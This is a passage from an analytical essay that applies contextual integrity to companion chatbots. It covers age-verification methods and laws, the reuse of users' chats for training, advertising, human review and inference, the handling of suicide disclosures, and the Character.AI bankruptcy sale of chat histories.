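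Linking a user's verified identity to her chats changes the information type in each later flow. An employee who read that she had stopped taking her antidepressants would then be reading about the health of a named woman rather than an unnamed user. The same is true of an advertiser, a thief, a court or a company that buys the business.

An operator can reduce the danger by leaving the identity document with the verification vendor and receiving only the result. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent. The chance that both leak in the same year is one in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02), compared with one in 50 if a single company holds everything. Real leaks are less independent, since an intruder may use one company's access to get into the other. A court could also order both companies to produce their records.

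Prompt deletion also reduces the number of documents exposed to a thief at any moment, which is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days the vendor keeps them. A vendor that receives 2,000 a day holds about 14,000 if it deletes them after a week and about 2.2 million if it keeps them for three years.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor and may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages. Discord isn't a companion chatbot, but the breach supports the Reddit user's warning. It also shows a limit of outsourcing, since the contractor held the IDs. They were used for appeals, which an operator may guard less carefully than the original age check.

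### Bars, children and regulators

Bars, casinos and cinemas check people's ages, and few customers think this violates their privacy, so age checks are not wrong in themselves. But a doorman typically looks at the date of birth, hands the card back and keeps no copy. He doesn't check people who are obviously over forty, and he doesn't record what customers later tell the barman. A chatbot operator that relies on this comparison should therefore learn only whether a customer is old enough and keep nothing that names them.

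Harm to children is a more serious objection, as Italy's case against Replika shows. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, describes the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. Luka, Replika's developer, said that the service excluded minors, but sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender. The service had no means of blocking people who said they were under 18, and the chatbot could give them sexually explicit replies. The decision also refers to cases of self-harm that foreign media had linked to the chatbot.

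The Garante concluded that the lack of an age check itself breached data minimisation. Luka intended its service for adults, so it did not need the data it processed about children. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because verification can prevent inappropriate flows as well as create them. An age check sends a little information about every user, but it may stop a thirteen-year-old from confiding in a service that was not meant for her.

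The decision gives less support to document checks. In June 2023 the Garante had ordered Luka to add an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop children who had been refused from trying again with another birth date. It also wanted a plan for keeping minors out, possibly with software that looked for signs of age in what users wrote. Luka introduced a birth-date gate and a 24-hour block. By April 2025 the Garante had found three faults:

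- Users could change their date of birth after signing up, and Luka didn't check the new one. A child could enter a false date, correct it later and keep the account.
- The block didn't work in a browser's private mode, where a child could register again with another email address, even an invented one.
- The software asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18.

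The Garante ordered Luka to correct these faults but didn't require anyone to upload a passport. It also rejected the excuse that no common standard yet guarantees an effective age check.

The Garante's *AI*, a press release from May 2025, gives the Replika fine as €5 million and notes a pending appeal. The fine also covered failures to identify a legal basis for using people's data and to explain that use properly, so the amount doesn't reflect the missing age check alone. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same regulator's larger fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point. A court could also annul the Replika fine on procedural grounds without rejecting the reasoning about children.

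Software that infers age from users' conversations avoids the need for documents, but it also intrudes on privacy. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such inference from verification and estimation. To detect clues such as a mention of a maths teacher, the software has to examine what all users confide in the chatbot, for a purpose other than replying. This monitoring is easier to justify if the software only switches the chatbot to a safer setting and keeps no record of the inferred age.

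### What New York will require

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law in October 2026, saying there had been "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). The law, *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars operators from providing certain "unsafe" features until they have used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

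The law covers far more products than the state's earlier definition of an AI companion. It applies to generative AI systems that converse in ordinary language and adapt to the user, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The list of unsafe features includes encouraging self-harm and producing sexually explicit material, which a child plainly shouldn't encounter. But it also includes:

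- suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- asking about the user's emotions without being prompted
- using personal information that the user disclosed in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before

These features are most of what distinguishes a companion from an assistant. An adult in New York who refuses the check can still talk to a chatbot, but it can't remember the next day that she was anxious about her mother's operation. The law therefore requires her to prove her age if she wants a continuing relationship with the chatbot.

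The text includes safeguards against excessive collection. Until the attorney general issues more detailed rules, operators must offer more than one method of checking age. They must delete what they collect immediately after the attempt to check age, unless another law requires them to keep it, and they may not use it for anything else. A user's own statement is enough to establish that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult.

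At least one of the methods must either avoid government ID or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. An operator could apparently satisfy this rule by offering a choice between a document upload and a facial scan. Dana could then get her companion back only by showing the operator or its vendor her licence or her face. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every operator to offer an anonymous method.

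An operator that is legally required to check ages has a good defence against users who blame it for checking at all, but it is still responsible for the method it chooses. At the evaluation stage, an analyst can also ask whether legislators were right to require the checks. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) reports that 25 American states had active age-verification laws in January 2026. The courts have so far been receptive to such laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law on pornographic websites by six votes to three. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law to place some burden on adults' speech if the law serves an important aim and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

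Companion chatbots aren't generally pornography, and Littlejohn (2026), in *Age-Gating for Contract, not Content*, notes that attempts to extend age checks to other content face constitutional and political obstacles. Littlejohn therefore argues from contract law that digital businesses deal with children directly as customers and bypass their parents. The argument applies to companion apps because a child who signs up accepts terms that let the company store what she confides. The Garante likewise held that Luka had to verify whether users could enter into a contract. The Reddit user who complained about imaginary characters argued that protecting teenagers was their parents' job, not the operator's. Littlejohn would reply that parents can't do that job if the company never involves them.

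### The case against checking everyone

The best-developed alternative would not require adults to prove their age. Ambrose (2026) makes the case for it in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Ambrose accepts that child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalisation of young people show a clear need for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying methods that have already failed on social media. Requiring age checks of all users inconveniences adults and forces chatbot companies to collect personal information they might otherwise not have.

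Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on a child's phone or computer, and the operating system would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content for flagged users. In contextual integrity terms, only children would be the subjects of a new flow, so Dana's phone would send nothing about her.

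The proposal depends on parents to set the flag. A child whose parents never set it, or who borrows an unflagged device, would look like an adult to the service. These may be the children who most need protection, since a lonely teenager with inattentive parents has more reason than most to confide in a chatbot. The flag also probably wouldn't satisfy New York's law on its own, because a missing flag doesn't establish that the user is an adult.

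Regulators can also put more of the burden on the company. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California enacted a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. An audit can establish whether a chatbot encourages self-harm without requiring users to show identification, and a safer chatbot also protects vulnerable adults, who would pass an age check. But an audit can't make an erotic character suitable for a twelve-year-old, so some adult features still need to be kept separate.

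### Four methods compared

The methods of checking age differ in nearly every parameter. In the table, the subject is always the user.

| Method | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared birth date | The user | The operator | A date, true or false | On the user's word |
| Facial age estimation | The user | A vendor or the operator, or nobody else if the check runs on the user's device | An image of the face, and an estimated age | As a condition of entry, usually with a promise of deletion |
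| Document upload | The user | A vendor, the operator or both | Name, face, birth date, document number and often address | As a condition of entry, usually with a promise of deletion |
| Third-party token | The token's issuer, through the user's device | The operator | Over 18 or not | As a condition of entry, without revealing a name |

A self-declared date costs adults little privacy, and any child who can subtract can get past it.

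Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age without identifying them. Its errors matter most near the age limit. Suppose the estimates scatter around a person's true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. With a limit of 18, about 37% of people who are exactly 17 would pass. If the operator required an estimated age of 21, only about 9% of them would pass, but about 63% of people who are exactly 20 would fail. Those young adults would then need another method, probably a document, while middle-aged users would rarely need one.

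A document upload shows a user's exact age if the document is real and belongs to that user. This method often also collects an image of the user's face, through a selfie meant to confirm that the document is theirs.

A token lets a service rely on an age check done by someone else. An issuer, such as a bank or a government agency, checks Dana's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When the companion app requests proof of age, the phone sends a proof that she is over 18, and the app verifies the signature. If the app has to contact the issuer each time, the issuer learns that Dana uses a companion chatbot. Anonymous credentials avoid this, and they also prevent services from identifying her through the proof or recognising her from one site to the next.

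Even an anonymous age token can be inappropriate. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), which examines this kind of check on pornographic websites, argues that whether privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) protect privacy depends on the context, even when they reveal only the minimum. It warns that abusive verification could weaken people's ability to manage their own identities online. A check that takes users almost no effort is also easy to demand everywhere, including for harmless stories. Operators should therefore have to show why a feature must be restricted to adults before asking for even this minimal proof.

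An age check's purpose can't justify it if the check doesn't work. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks on adult websites in Europe and found most methods, including facial estimation and documents combined with selfies, largely ineffective in practice. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are minors, and half the minors get round the check. If the service requires identity documents, 950 adults hand them over to keep out 25 children. Some people would accept this to prevent even one death. But the adults would reveal far less for the same protection if they sent only a token, so the choice of method matters even to someone who puts children's safety first.

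### Which checks are justified

Making document upload the only way for adults to verify their age fails the evaluation stage. It reveals far more than the operator needs, can link a name to a log of intimate conversations, and discourages users from confiding in the chatbot, which is the purpose of the service. Protecting children is a strong reason to establish age, but not a reason to learn Dana's address. Upload is easier to defend as one option among several, or as a last resort for adults whom another method has misclassified as children. In those cases, the vendor should keep the document from the operator and delete it immediately.

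Facial estimation passes if it runs on the user's device, sends only the result, and there is a reasonable alternative for people it misjudges. The case is harder to decide when the image goes to a company's server, because someone else then receives an image of Dana's face. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) distinguishes these two architectures. An unlinkable token passes most easily, as long as the feature should be limited to adults and people without the credential have another way to qualify. According to the digital-rights group EFF, no available technology is entirely private, fully accurate and able to cover the whole population, which is a good reason to require a choice of methods.

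For adults, a self-declared date of birth is acceptable on privacy grounds and may be enough for ordinary conversation or non-sexual fiction. It is too weak for erotic roleplay, because a child who lies about their age could be seriously harmed. It also won't be lawful in New York for the listed companion features.

The answers change for minors, because an honest minor doesn't need to prove anything. New York lets a minor declare that she is under 18 and receive the restricted version, so the operator learns only that fact and has no reason to ask for more. A token works similarly if the restricted version is the default, because only adults who want the other features have to send anything.

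Requiring users to upload ID is harder to justify for minors than for adults. Many minors have no suitable ID, and those who do would give a company a lasting record of their identity only to be refused access. A facial scan raises the same objection unless the image stays on the device. An operator also shouldn't tell a teenager's parents what she wrote when she fails a check. Her age may be a good reason to withhold an erotic character, but she may have been asking the chatbot how to tell her parents that she is gay.

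## Reuse: training, advertising, human review and inference

An operator can reuse conversations for as long as it keeps them. Suppose Dana writes, "I stopped taking my antidepressants three weeks ago," and her companion answers. Anything else the operator does with that sentence is downstream reuse. The main kinds are training, advertising, human review and inference. They change different parameters of the information flow, so each needs to be judged separately.

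| Use of Dana's message | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | The companion, and the operator as its provider | Use of psychiatric medication | In confidence, to answer her |
| Training | The operator as a developer of models, and possibly later users | Her wording, with or without her name | To improve the product, usually by default |
| Advertising | The operator as a seller of advertisements | A topic or interest drawn from her words | For an advertiser's payment |
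| Human review | An employee or contractor | Her words and often the messages around them | To check quality or safety |
| Profiling | The operator as a profiler | A new fact, such as "probably depressed" | Without Dana having disclosed it |

Dana is the subject throughout. The operator becomes the sender if it passes her message to a contractor, but if the message stays inside the company, only the operator's role and purpose change.

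### What operators claim the right to do

For *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan and colleagues read the privacy policies and terms of service of six popular romantic services, three Western (Replika, Nomi and Ani, a character within the chatbot Grok) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded every document independently, and the team discussed unclear cases. The newest document dates from December 2025, so some terms may have changed since.

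All six operators reserved the right to use conversations to train or improve their systems, and only three let users refuse. Grok had a switch in its settings, Zhumengdao required a written request, and Maoxiang allowed either. Replika's users granted a licence that was "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable". Grok's terms permitted use for "any purpose", which conflicted with its privacy policy. Replika and Maoxiang listed marketing among their purposes, while Grok ruled it out. The three Western services let authorised staff read conversations, and Maoxiang mentioned outside review companies. None explained in detail when it would share a conversation or how often it did so.

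Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that general AI services have similar clauses, and they didn't test whether romantic services are worse. They also argue that perpetual licences defeat the purpose of the opt-outs. This may go too far, since users could still try to hold a company to a promise in its privacy policy. But when two documents conflict, users can't tell which one the company will follow.

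One Reddit user in Azam and colleagues' material called a clause letting users keep "full ownership" of what they write "a hollow promise". Ownership wouldn't help Dana much anyway, because her complaint would be that somebody had learned about her health, and copyright only governs who may copy her sentence.

### Training a model

Engineers train a language model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. One message among millions usually changes those numbers very little, but a model can memorise text that is distinctive or often repeated, and may later reproduce it for a stranger. When Dana's message is used for training, the engineers who prepare the training set become new recipients of it, and later users of the model may too.

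Training on Dana's message without asking is a prima facie violation under the norms of therapy, as it is under those of friendship and private writing. An operator might reply that a therapist who has treated Dana will probably treat the next patient better, and nobody calls that a breach of confidence. But the therapist keeps what she learned in her own memory, still owes Dana confidentiality and can decide what not to repeat, while the operator makes another copy of Dana's words and gives it to people she wasn't confiding in. Training is closer to publishing a case study, for which a therapist normally disguises the patient and asks permission.

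Training on many such conversations has a real benefit, since the model might respond better to the next person who stops taking medication. The likely harm to Dana is small, though exposure would be serious, and removing her name wouldn't remove the other details that identify her. The effect on the purpose of the exchange matters more in the evaluation. The Reddit user who objected to training on roleplay had cancelled a paid subscription and deleted everything after a policy change. This user wanted a choice about training and pointed out that some people use the service to regulate their emotions. One person's reaction doesn't show how many others would leave or say less, but operators can avoid the risk by training on conversations from volunteers or paid writers.

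Training on intimate chats by default therefore fails the evaluation. Adapting a companion to Dana alone is different, though engineers may also call it training. If only her own companion uses what it learns from her messages, the information stays with the recipient she chose and is used for the purpose she chose.

### Advertising

An advertiser can benefit from Dana's words without receiving them. The largest companies keep the conversations and sell the chance to show advertisements to people who have talked about a particular subject.

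Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to help choose content and advertisements, starting on 16 December 2025. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month. According to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026), a comparison based on the companies' own pages, the practice covered typed and spoken chats everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea by early December 2026. Meta lets users adjust which advertisements they see, but Zoltan found no setting that excludes their chats from ad targeting. A working group of Japan's communications ministry reviewed the practice and found that it applies to users aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

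Meta excludes some subjects from ad targeting, including religious views, political opinions, health and ethnicity, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*. Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp affect advertising on Meta's other services only if the user has linked the accounts.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to 89 countries by late October, on its free and cheapest paid plans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that OpenAI chose them from the current conversation and didn't use past chats or memories. But Zoltan later reported that where OpenAI offers personalised advertising, it is on by default and may draw on past chats, saved memories and reactions to earlier advertisements,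 though users can turn it off. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI still relies on the current chat, language and rough location. It says it shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

Microsoft's Copilot shows advertisements. In early December, Claude, Perplexity and Google's Gemini app had none, although Google was reportedly hiring someone to introduce them.

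Under these rules, Dana's sentence about her antidepressants shouldn't lead to an advertisement from Meta or OpenAI. The exclusions are less certain to cover a message saying that she can't sleep, feels alone, or has been left by her boyfriend. They also require software to classify what she confides, because it has to recognise that a message concerns mental health before it can exclude it.

OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and can't see the chats. This removes part of the objection to the advertiser who read Dana's messages. But an advertiser can still learn something from a click. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers could target conversation topics. A mattress company that advertises only to people discussing insomnia can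 guess why a visitor clicked on its ad.

Information also flows towards the operator. The same tests found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers for OpenAI to match with its users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list, and OpenAI says it usually deletes the file within 24 hours. An online pharmacy that uploaded its customer list would still be telling OpenAI who its customers were. Zoltan's own site found that a tracking tool on a telehealth website had sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Meta would use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalise its AI's replies as well. Users could turn off the personalisation but not the collection. A companion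 that did this would break the norm that it may use what people tell it but shouldn't collect information about them from elsewhere.

Promises about advertising systems don't cover every tracker on a chatbot's website. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that after researchers refused cookies, about four-fifths of the third-party services they had found remained active.

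Zoltan compares an advertisement based only on the current chat to a shop assistant who hears a question and points to a shelf. Zoltan adds that the shop assistant then forgets the customer, whereas personalised advertising uses stored information about them. The comparison works well for someone who asks a general assistant about a weekend in Vienna, because that person is already shopping. It works less well for a companion chatbot. If Dana's friend took commission for steering her towards a product whenever she seemed low, Dana would feel betrayed even if the friend told no one what she had said.

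Part of that betrayal is disloyalty, which isn't only a privacy matter. But the friend is also using a confidence for a purpose Dana didn't share it for, so the practice is a prima facie violation if role or use counts as a parameter. Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that targeted advertising serves advertising networks while arguably harming the people they profile, and cited evidence that it discriminates by gender and race and makes people trust online shops less. Trust matters more to a confidant than to a shop. Advertising based on confidences therefore fails the evaluation, even when the advertiser receives only totals, though advertising based on a plain shopping question can pass.

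### Review by staff and contractors

Human review changes the recipient from software to a person, who can understand what Dana wrote, remember it and perhaps recognise her. One Reddit user asked an operator which conversations its developers and support staff could open, how it would protect them in a breach, and what safeguards existed for users who might later become employees. The last question is practical, because a user who took a job at the company could find that her new colleagues had read her confessions. People generally keep such things from colleagues even when they tell strangers.

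Staff can be fairly likely to read at least one of a frequent user's messages, even if the operator can point out that they read only a tiny share overall. Suppose an operator picks one message in 10,000 at random for review, and Dana sends 40 a day. After six months she has sent about 7,300. The chance that a reviewer has read at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,300, or about 52%. A reviewer who also sees the surrounding conversation can learn a great deal from a single selected message.

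Routine grading of replies is clearly acceptable only under the norms of a consumer service, and then only if the check is limited and requires real messages. Often it doesn't, because staff can write test conversations or grade those that users have chosen to report. Sending the messages to a contractor gives another company and its employees access to them, and the contractor should owe Dana the same confidentiality as the operator. An operator that can't identify the readers has no basis for claiming that they owe her that confidentiality.

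### Inference

Dana told her companion about the antidepressants, but not that she was depressed, slept badly or might lose her job. Software could still guess all three. A Reddit user whose VPN masked their location found it "scary" when a chatbot guessed that they lived in Germany.

Nissenbaum describes this kind of guess as a step up a "data food chain", in which analysts derive higher-order facts from lower-order data. An early case was database matching, in which officials could compare a list of people on welfare with the federal payroll to find possible fraud that neither list showed by itself. Later, the American retailer Target worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant.

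Nissenbaum holds that a fact inferred from personal data needs its own evaluation, even if the company obtained the data properly. The soundness of the mathematics behind the inference doesn't affect the result. Companies often reason instead that they may use whatever they can infer from properly obtained data, so the relaxed norms for buying vitamins would carry over to a pregnancy inferred from those purchases. But if the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook doesn't become an appropriate recipient by deducing it from a list of friends. Nissenbaum also doesn't hold that the strict norms for pregnancy automatically apply to every sale of vitamins.

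She compares this with fertiliser bombs, which nobody considers acceptable just because people can buy the ingredients legally. After such attacks, American officials proposed that buyers of one ingredient, ammonium nitrate, register because of what people could make from it. Similarly, an operator may have to restrict harmless-looking data because of what they reveal together.

Inference can be appropriate. A companion that noticed Dana's flat tone and spoke more gently would stay within the norms of friendship, as a good friend would do the same. "Dana seems depressed" is a new type of information, since she didn't say it, but the recipient and purpose still fit those norms. They no longer fit if the operator stores the label and uses it to time an offer of a premium subscription. European law classifies inferred facts by what they reveal. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, regulators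 regard a health condition predicted from someone's shopping as health data, and California's privacy law expressly includes inferences in its definition of personal information.

#### The time of a message

The theory has more trouble with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, the raw signals at the bottom of the chain. A server records that Dana's message arrived at 03:12 and that she took 41 seconds to type it. People have no norm about a single arrival time because it means almost nothing by itself. A month of such times, however, shows when she sleeps. If her messages move from the evening to the small hours and become slower and shorter, software might infer that her mood has worsened. Nissenbaum gives the similar example of a system that predicts an impulsive personality from a phone's motion sensors and its owner's reaction times.

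*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that contextual integrity has a serious defect, because it covers only data with a clear meaning, such as age, and so can't identify violations by the many AI services that constantly make inferences. The objection is too strong for a fact such as "depressed", which has a meaning and therefore norms, but it is fairer for raw signals such as timestamps. Nissenbaum wrote that raw signals escape the norms entirely and that she had no full solution, but she thought it untenable to wait for clear breaches. Because companies usually know what they hope to derive, she proposed that they disclose it, answer for the results and have to show that these do no harm.

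A workable rule for companion chatbots would be that once an operator analyses the timing of messages to detect mood, the norms for information about mood should apply to both the analysis and the times, because the operator is now using the times as evidence of mood. OpenAI already makes a similar inference when it estimates users' ages from signals that include patterns of use. The rule helps less when software doesn't infer mood or any similar category and only learns that users with a certain pattern buy more at three in the morning. An analyst can still ask whom the practice singles out and whether it exploits them, but the five parameters of contextual integrity do little to answer those questions.

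Inferences can also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of an operator's 10,000 users are depressed, and its software infers depression from late-night messaging. If it flags 60% of the depressed users and 15% of everyone else, it labels 600 people correctly and 1,350 incorrectly, so about 69% of the labels are false. Many of the mislabeled users might be nurses on night shifts. The false label could still affect what they see or what the operator tells others about them.

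#### What people think of inferences

Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people to test whether attitudes to an inference depend on how far into the future it reaches. The survey, which Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, varied the type of information, the recipient (advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams) and "data distance", the psychological distance between a person and the AI's output. Respondents considered it more appropriate to pass on outputs about the present or near future than about the distant future, particularly when the outputs concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of outputs about the present or near future.

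"Dana is low tonight" should therefore be more acceptable than "Dana will probably relapse within two years", even for the same recipient. This makes sense because Dana could recognise or correct the first but has no way to check the second. But the vignettes described uses in the public interest, so they don't show how people would judge commercial ones. The researchers also haven't yet extended the work to chatbots.

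In the questionnaire for *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants rated whether each inference about them was accurate, intrusive or surprising. They separately rated whether they would be comfortable with the AI platform using it to improve conversations or advertisers using it to choose advertisements. A person can enjoy an accurate guess about herself and still object to an advertiser having it, and a study that asked only about comfort in general would miss that difference.

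### When consent would settle the matter

Dana's acceptance of the privacy policy does not by itself show that these uses are appropriate, though operators can cite it to defend all of them. Consent is only one of many transmission principles, so the analyst has to ask whether the norms of the setting make consent sufficient, and what kind of consent they require.

Friends may pass on information with consent. If Dana tells her friend, "You can mention this to my sister," the friend may do so. But that permission covers one fact and one person, whereas the policy didn't name the people who might read about her tablets. Zhan and colleagues also describe a temporal mismatch, in which users consent at registration but disclose most after becoming attached. Several of the operators they studied treated continued use as agreement to new terms, and under Grok's terms, a new date at the top of the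 document counted as notice of a change. By then, Dana may lose her companion if she refuses.

Users may struggle to find out what they have agreed to. *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the researchers asked Replika's operator on 28 March for a copy of the data it held about him and had received nothing by 10 August. This was a single request two years ago, but someone who can't see the record can hardly give informed permission to reuse it. Nissenbaum writes that "choosing is not mere picking", and consent to raw signals such as typing speed is weaker still, because few people know what a year of them might reveal.

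Real consent would look more like the permission people give a friend. Suppose the operator asks Dana whether two trained reviewers may read her last ten messages to improve how the companion discusses medication. It shows her the messages, promises to delete the copy after a month, and keeps the service the same if she refuses. If she agrees, the flow follows a transmission principle that already applies between friends, so there is no prima facie violation. If the operator wants to use the messages for training, it should also warn her before she decides that it may be unable to remove her words from the model later.

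The operator should make the request itself, in plain terms. If her companion asked her to agree as a favour, she would be deciding out of affection for the character rather than on the basis of information. Her consent also couldn't cover what she had written about her brother's illness, so the operator would have to leave those messages out.

### A message about suicide

Suppose Dana writes that she has counted her remaining tablets and will take them all tonight. The safety filter flags the message. The operator could send it to a human reviewer or, if she were fifteen, to a parent. Neither would normally see what she tells the chatbot in confidence, and she hasn't consented to either disclosure.

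The purposes of care give reasons both for and against disclosure. Patients may avoid a doctor they don't trust to keep a confidence. Similarly, someone who thinks that mentioning suicide will alert her parents may stop mentioning it to the companion, and she may not be telling anyone else. But keeping Dana's confidence can't serve her care if she dies tonight.

At the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Sophia Wushanley argued that privacy is one good among several and that a loss of privacy can be justified. Wushanley's example was a doctor deciding whether to reveal a patient's disease to people who may have caught it. On Nissenbaum's account, an appropriate disclosure involves no loss of privacy. Both views may support the same action in Dana's case, but Wushanley's makes it easier to see why the operator would still owe her an explanation and should reveal as little as possible.

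The answer depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. Suppose a service has a million users in a week and 500 are in immediate danger. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 450 people in danger and about 5,000 who aren't. If the operator contacted a family member each time, more than nine calls in ten would be mistaken. Now suppose trained reviewers read the flagged messages first, confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. About 405 real cases and 250 false ones remain, so around six calls in ten are justified. The reviewers read the messages of about 5,000 people who aren't in danger, but spare nearly all of those people a call to their families. They also dismiss 45 people who are in danger, which is a reason to show a helpline to everyone the filter flags.

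Applying the theory also requires knowing whether the message is part of a story, and whether Dana has a plan, the means and a time. The companion can ask her directly, and she may agree to call someone herself, in which case no new flow of information is necessary. Whether a flow to a reviewer is appropriate also depends on the reviewer's role. The norms of care recognise the role of a trained person who can reach emergency services in Dana's country. A contractor who can only tick a box would learn her secret without being able to help.

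If the user is fifteen, the analyst has to ask what the parents are like. Parents are usually best placed to remove the tablets and sit with their child, and most would want to know. But the child may be suicidal because a parent is violent, or because she fears what they will do when they learn that she is gay. The same conversation may reveal this, which is another reason for a person to read it before anyone contacts the parents. Azam and colleagues cite research suggesting that relying heavily on surveillance to protect teenagers can worsen privacy tensions for them. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a study of 19 American high-school students, about half of whom felt uneasy about tools that tracked their devices or behaviour. Neither finding concerns emergencies, but both are reasons to keep the threshold high.

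If Dana confirms a plan for tonight, or stops answering after describing one, sending the relevant messages to a trained reviewer passes the evaluation. So does contacting emergency services if the reviewer agrees that she is in danger. Dana is an adult, so her parents have no special claim to be told. With a fifteen-year-old in the same danger, the operator may alert a parent unless the conversation suggests that telling the parent would make her less safe, in which case it should contact emergency or child-protection services. The parent needs to know that she is in danger and what she plans to use, but doesn't need the transcript. If a user says that life feels pointless but has no plan, the companion should reply kindly and offer a helpline, and the operator should not share the message with anyone else.

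## Selling the conversations: the Character.AI bankruptcy

An operator that runs out of money may have little to sell except its software and its users' conversations. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling assets. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies wanted to sell or license nearly everything it owned, "free and clear" of other people's claims.

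### From the filing to the auction

The company divided the sale into two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, which made Disney a "stalking horse", a bidder whose opening offer others have to beat. Another buyer could take the rest, including the app, the brand and the users' accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's banker blamed litigation and regulatory trouble for the shortage of buyers.

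In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. The standard contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, objected on 27 October. The Trustee argued that the court couldn't approve any sale of customer data without first appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers. The company replied that the law didn't require an ombudsman because its privacy policy permitted the sale, but said it might consent to one. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged an appointment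 but didn't require it. According to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the court later ordered one, and on 18 November the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) explains that she must report to the court before the company can sell any assets.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child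 Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

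| | Platform sale | Disney licence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC | Disney Worldwide Services |
| Opening bid | $10 million in cash, plus some of the company's liabilities | $20 million |
| Winning bid | Over $32 million in cash and other consideration, of which $24.7 million is cash | $20 million |
| What the buyer gets | The app, brand and AI models, with adult users' accounts and chats | A non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some intellectual property, and some legal claims |
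| Personal data | Included, except for under-18 accounts | Apparently none, according to the Trustee |

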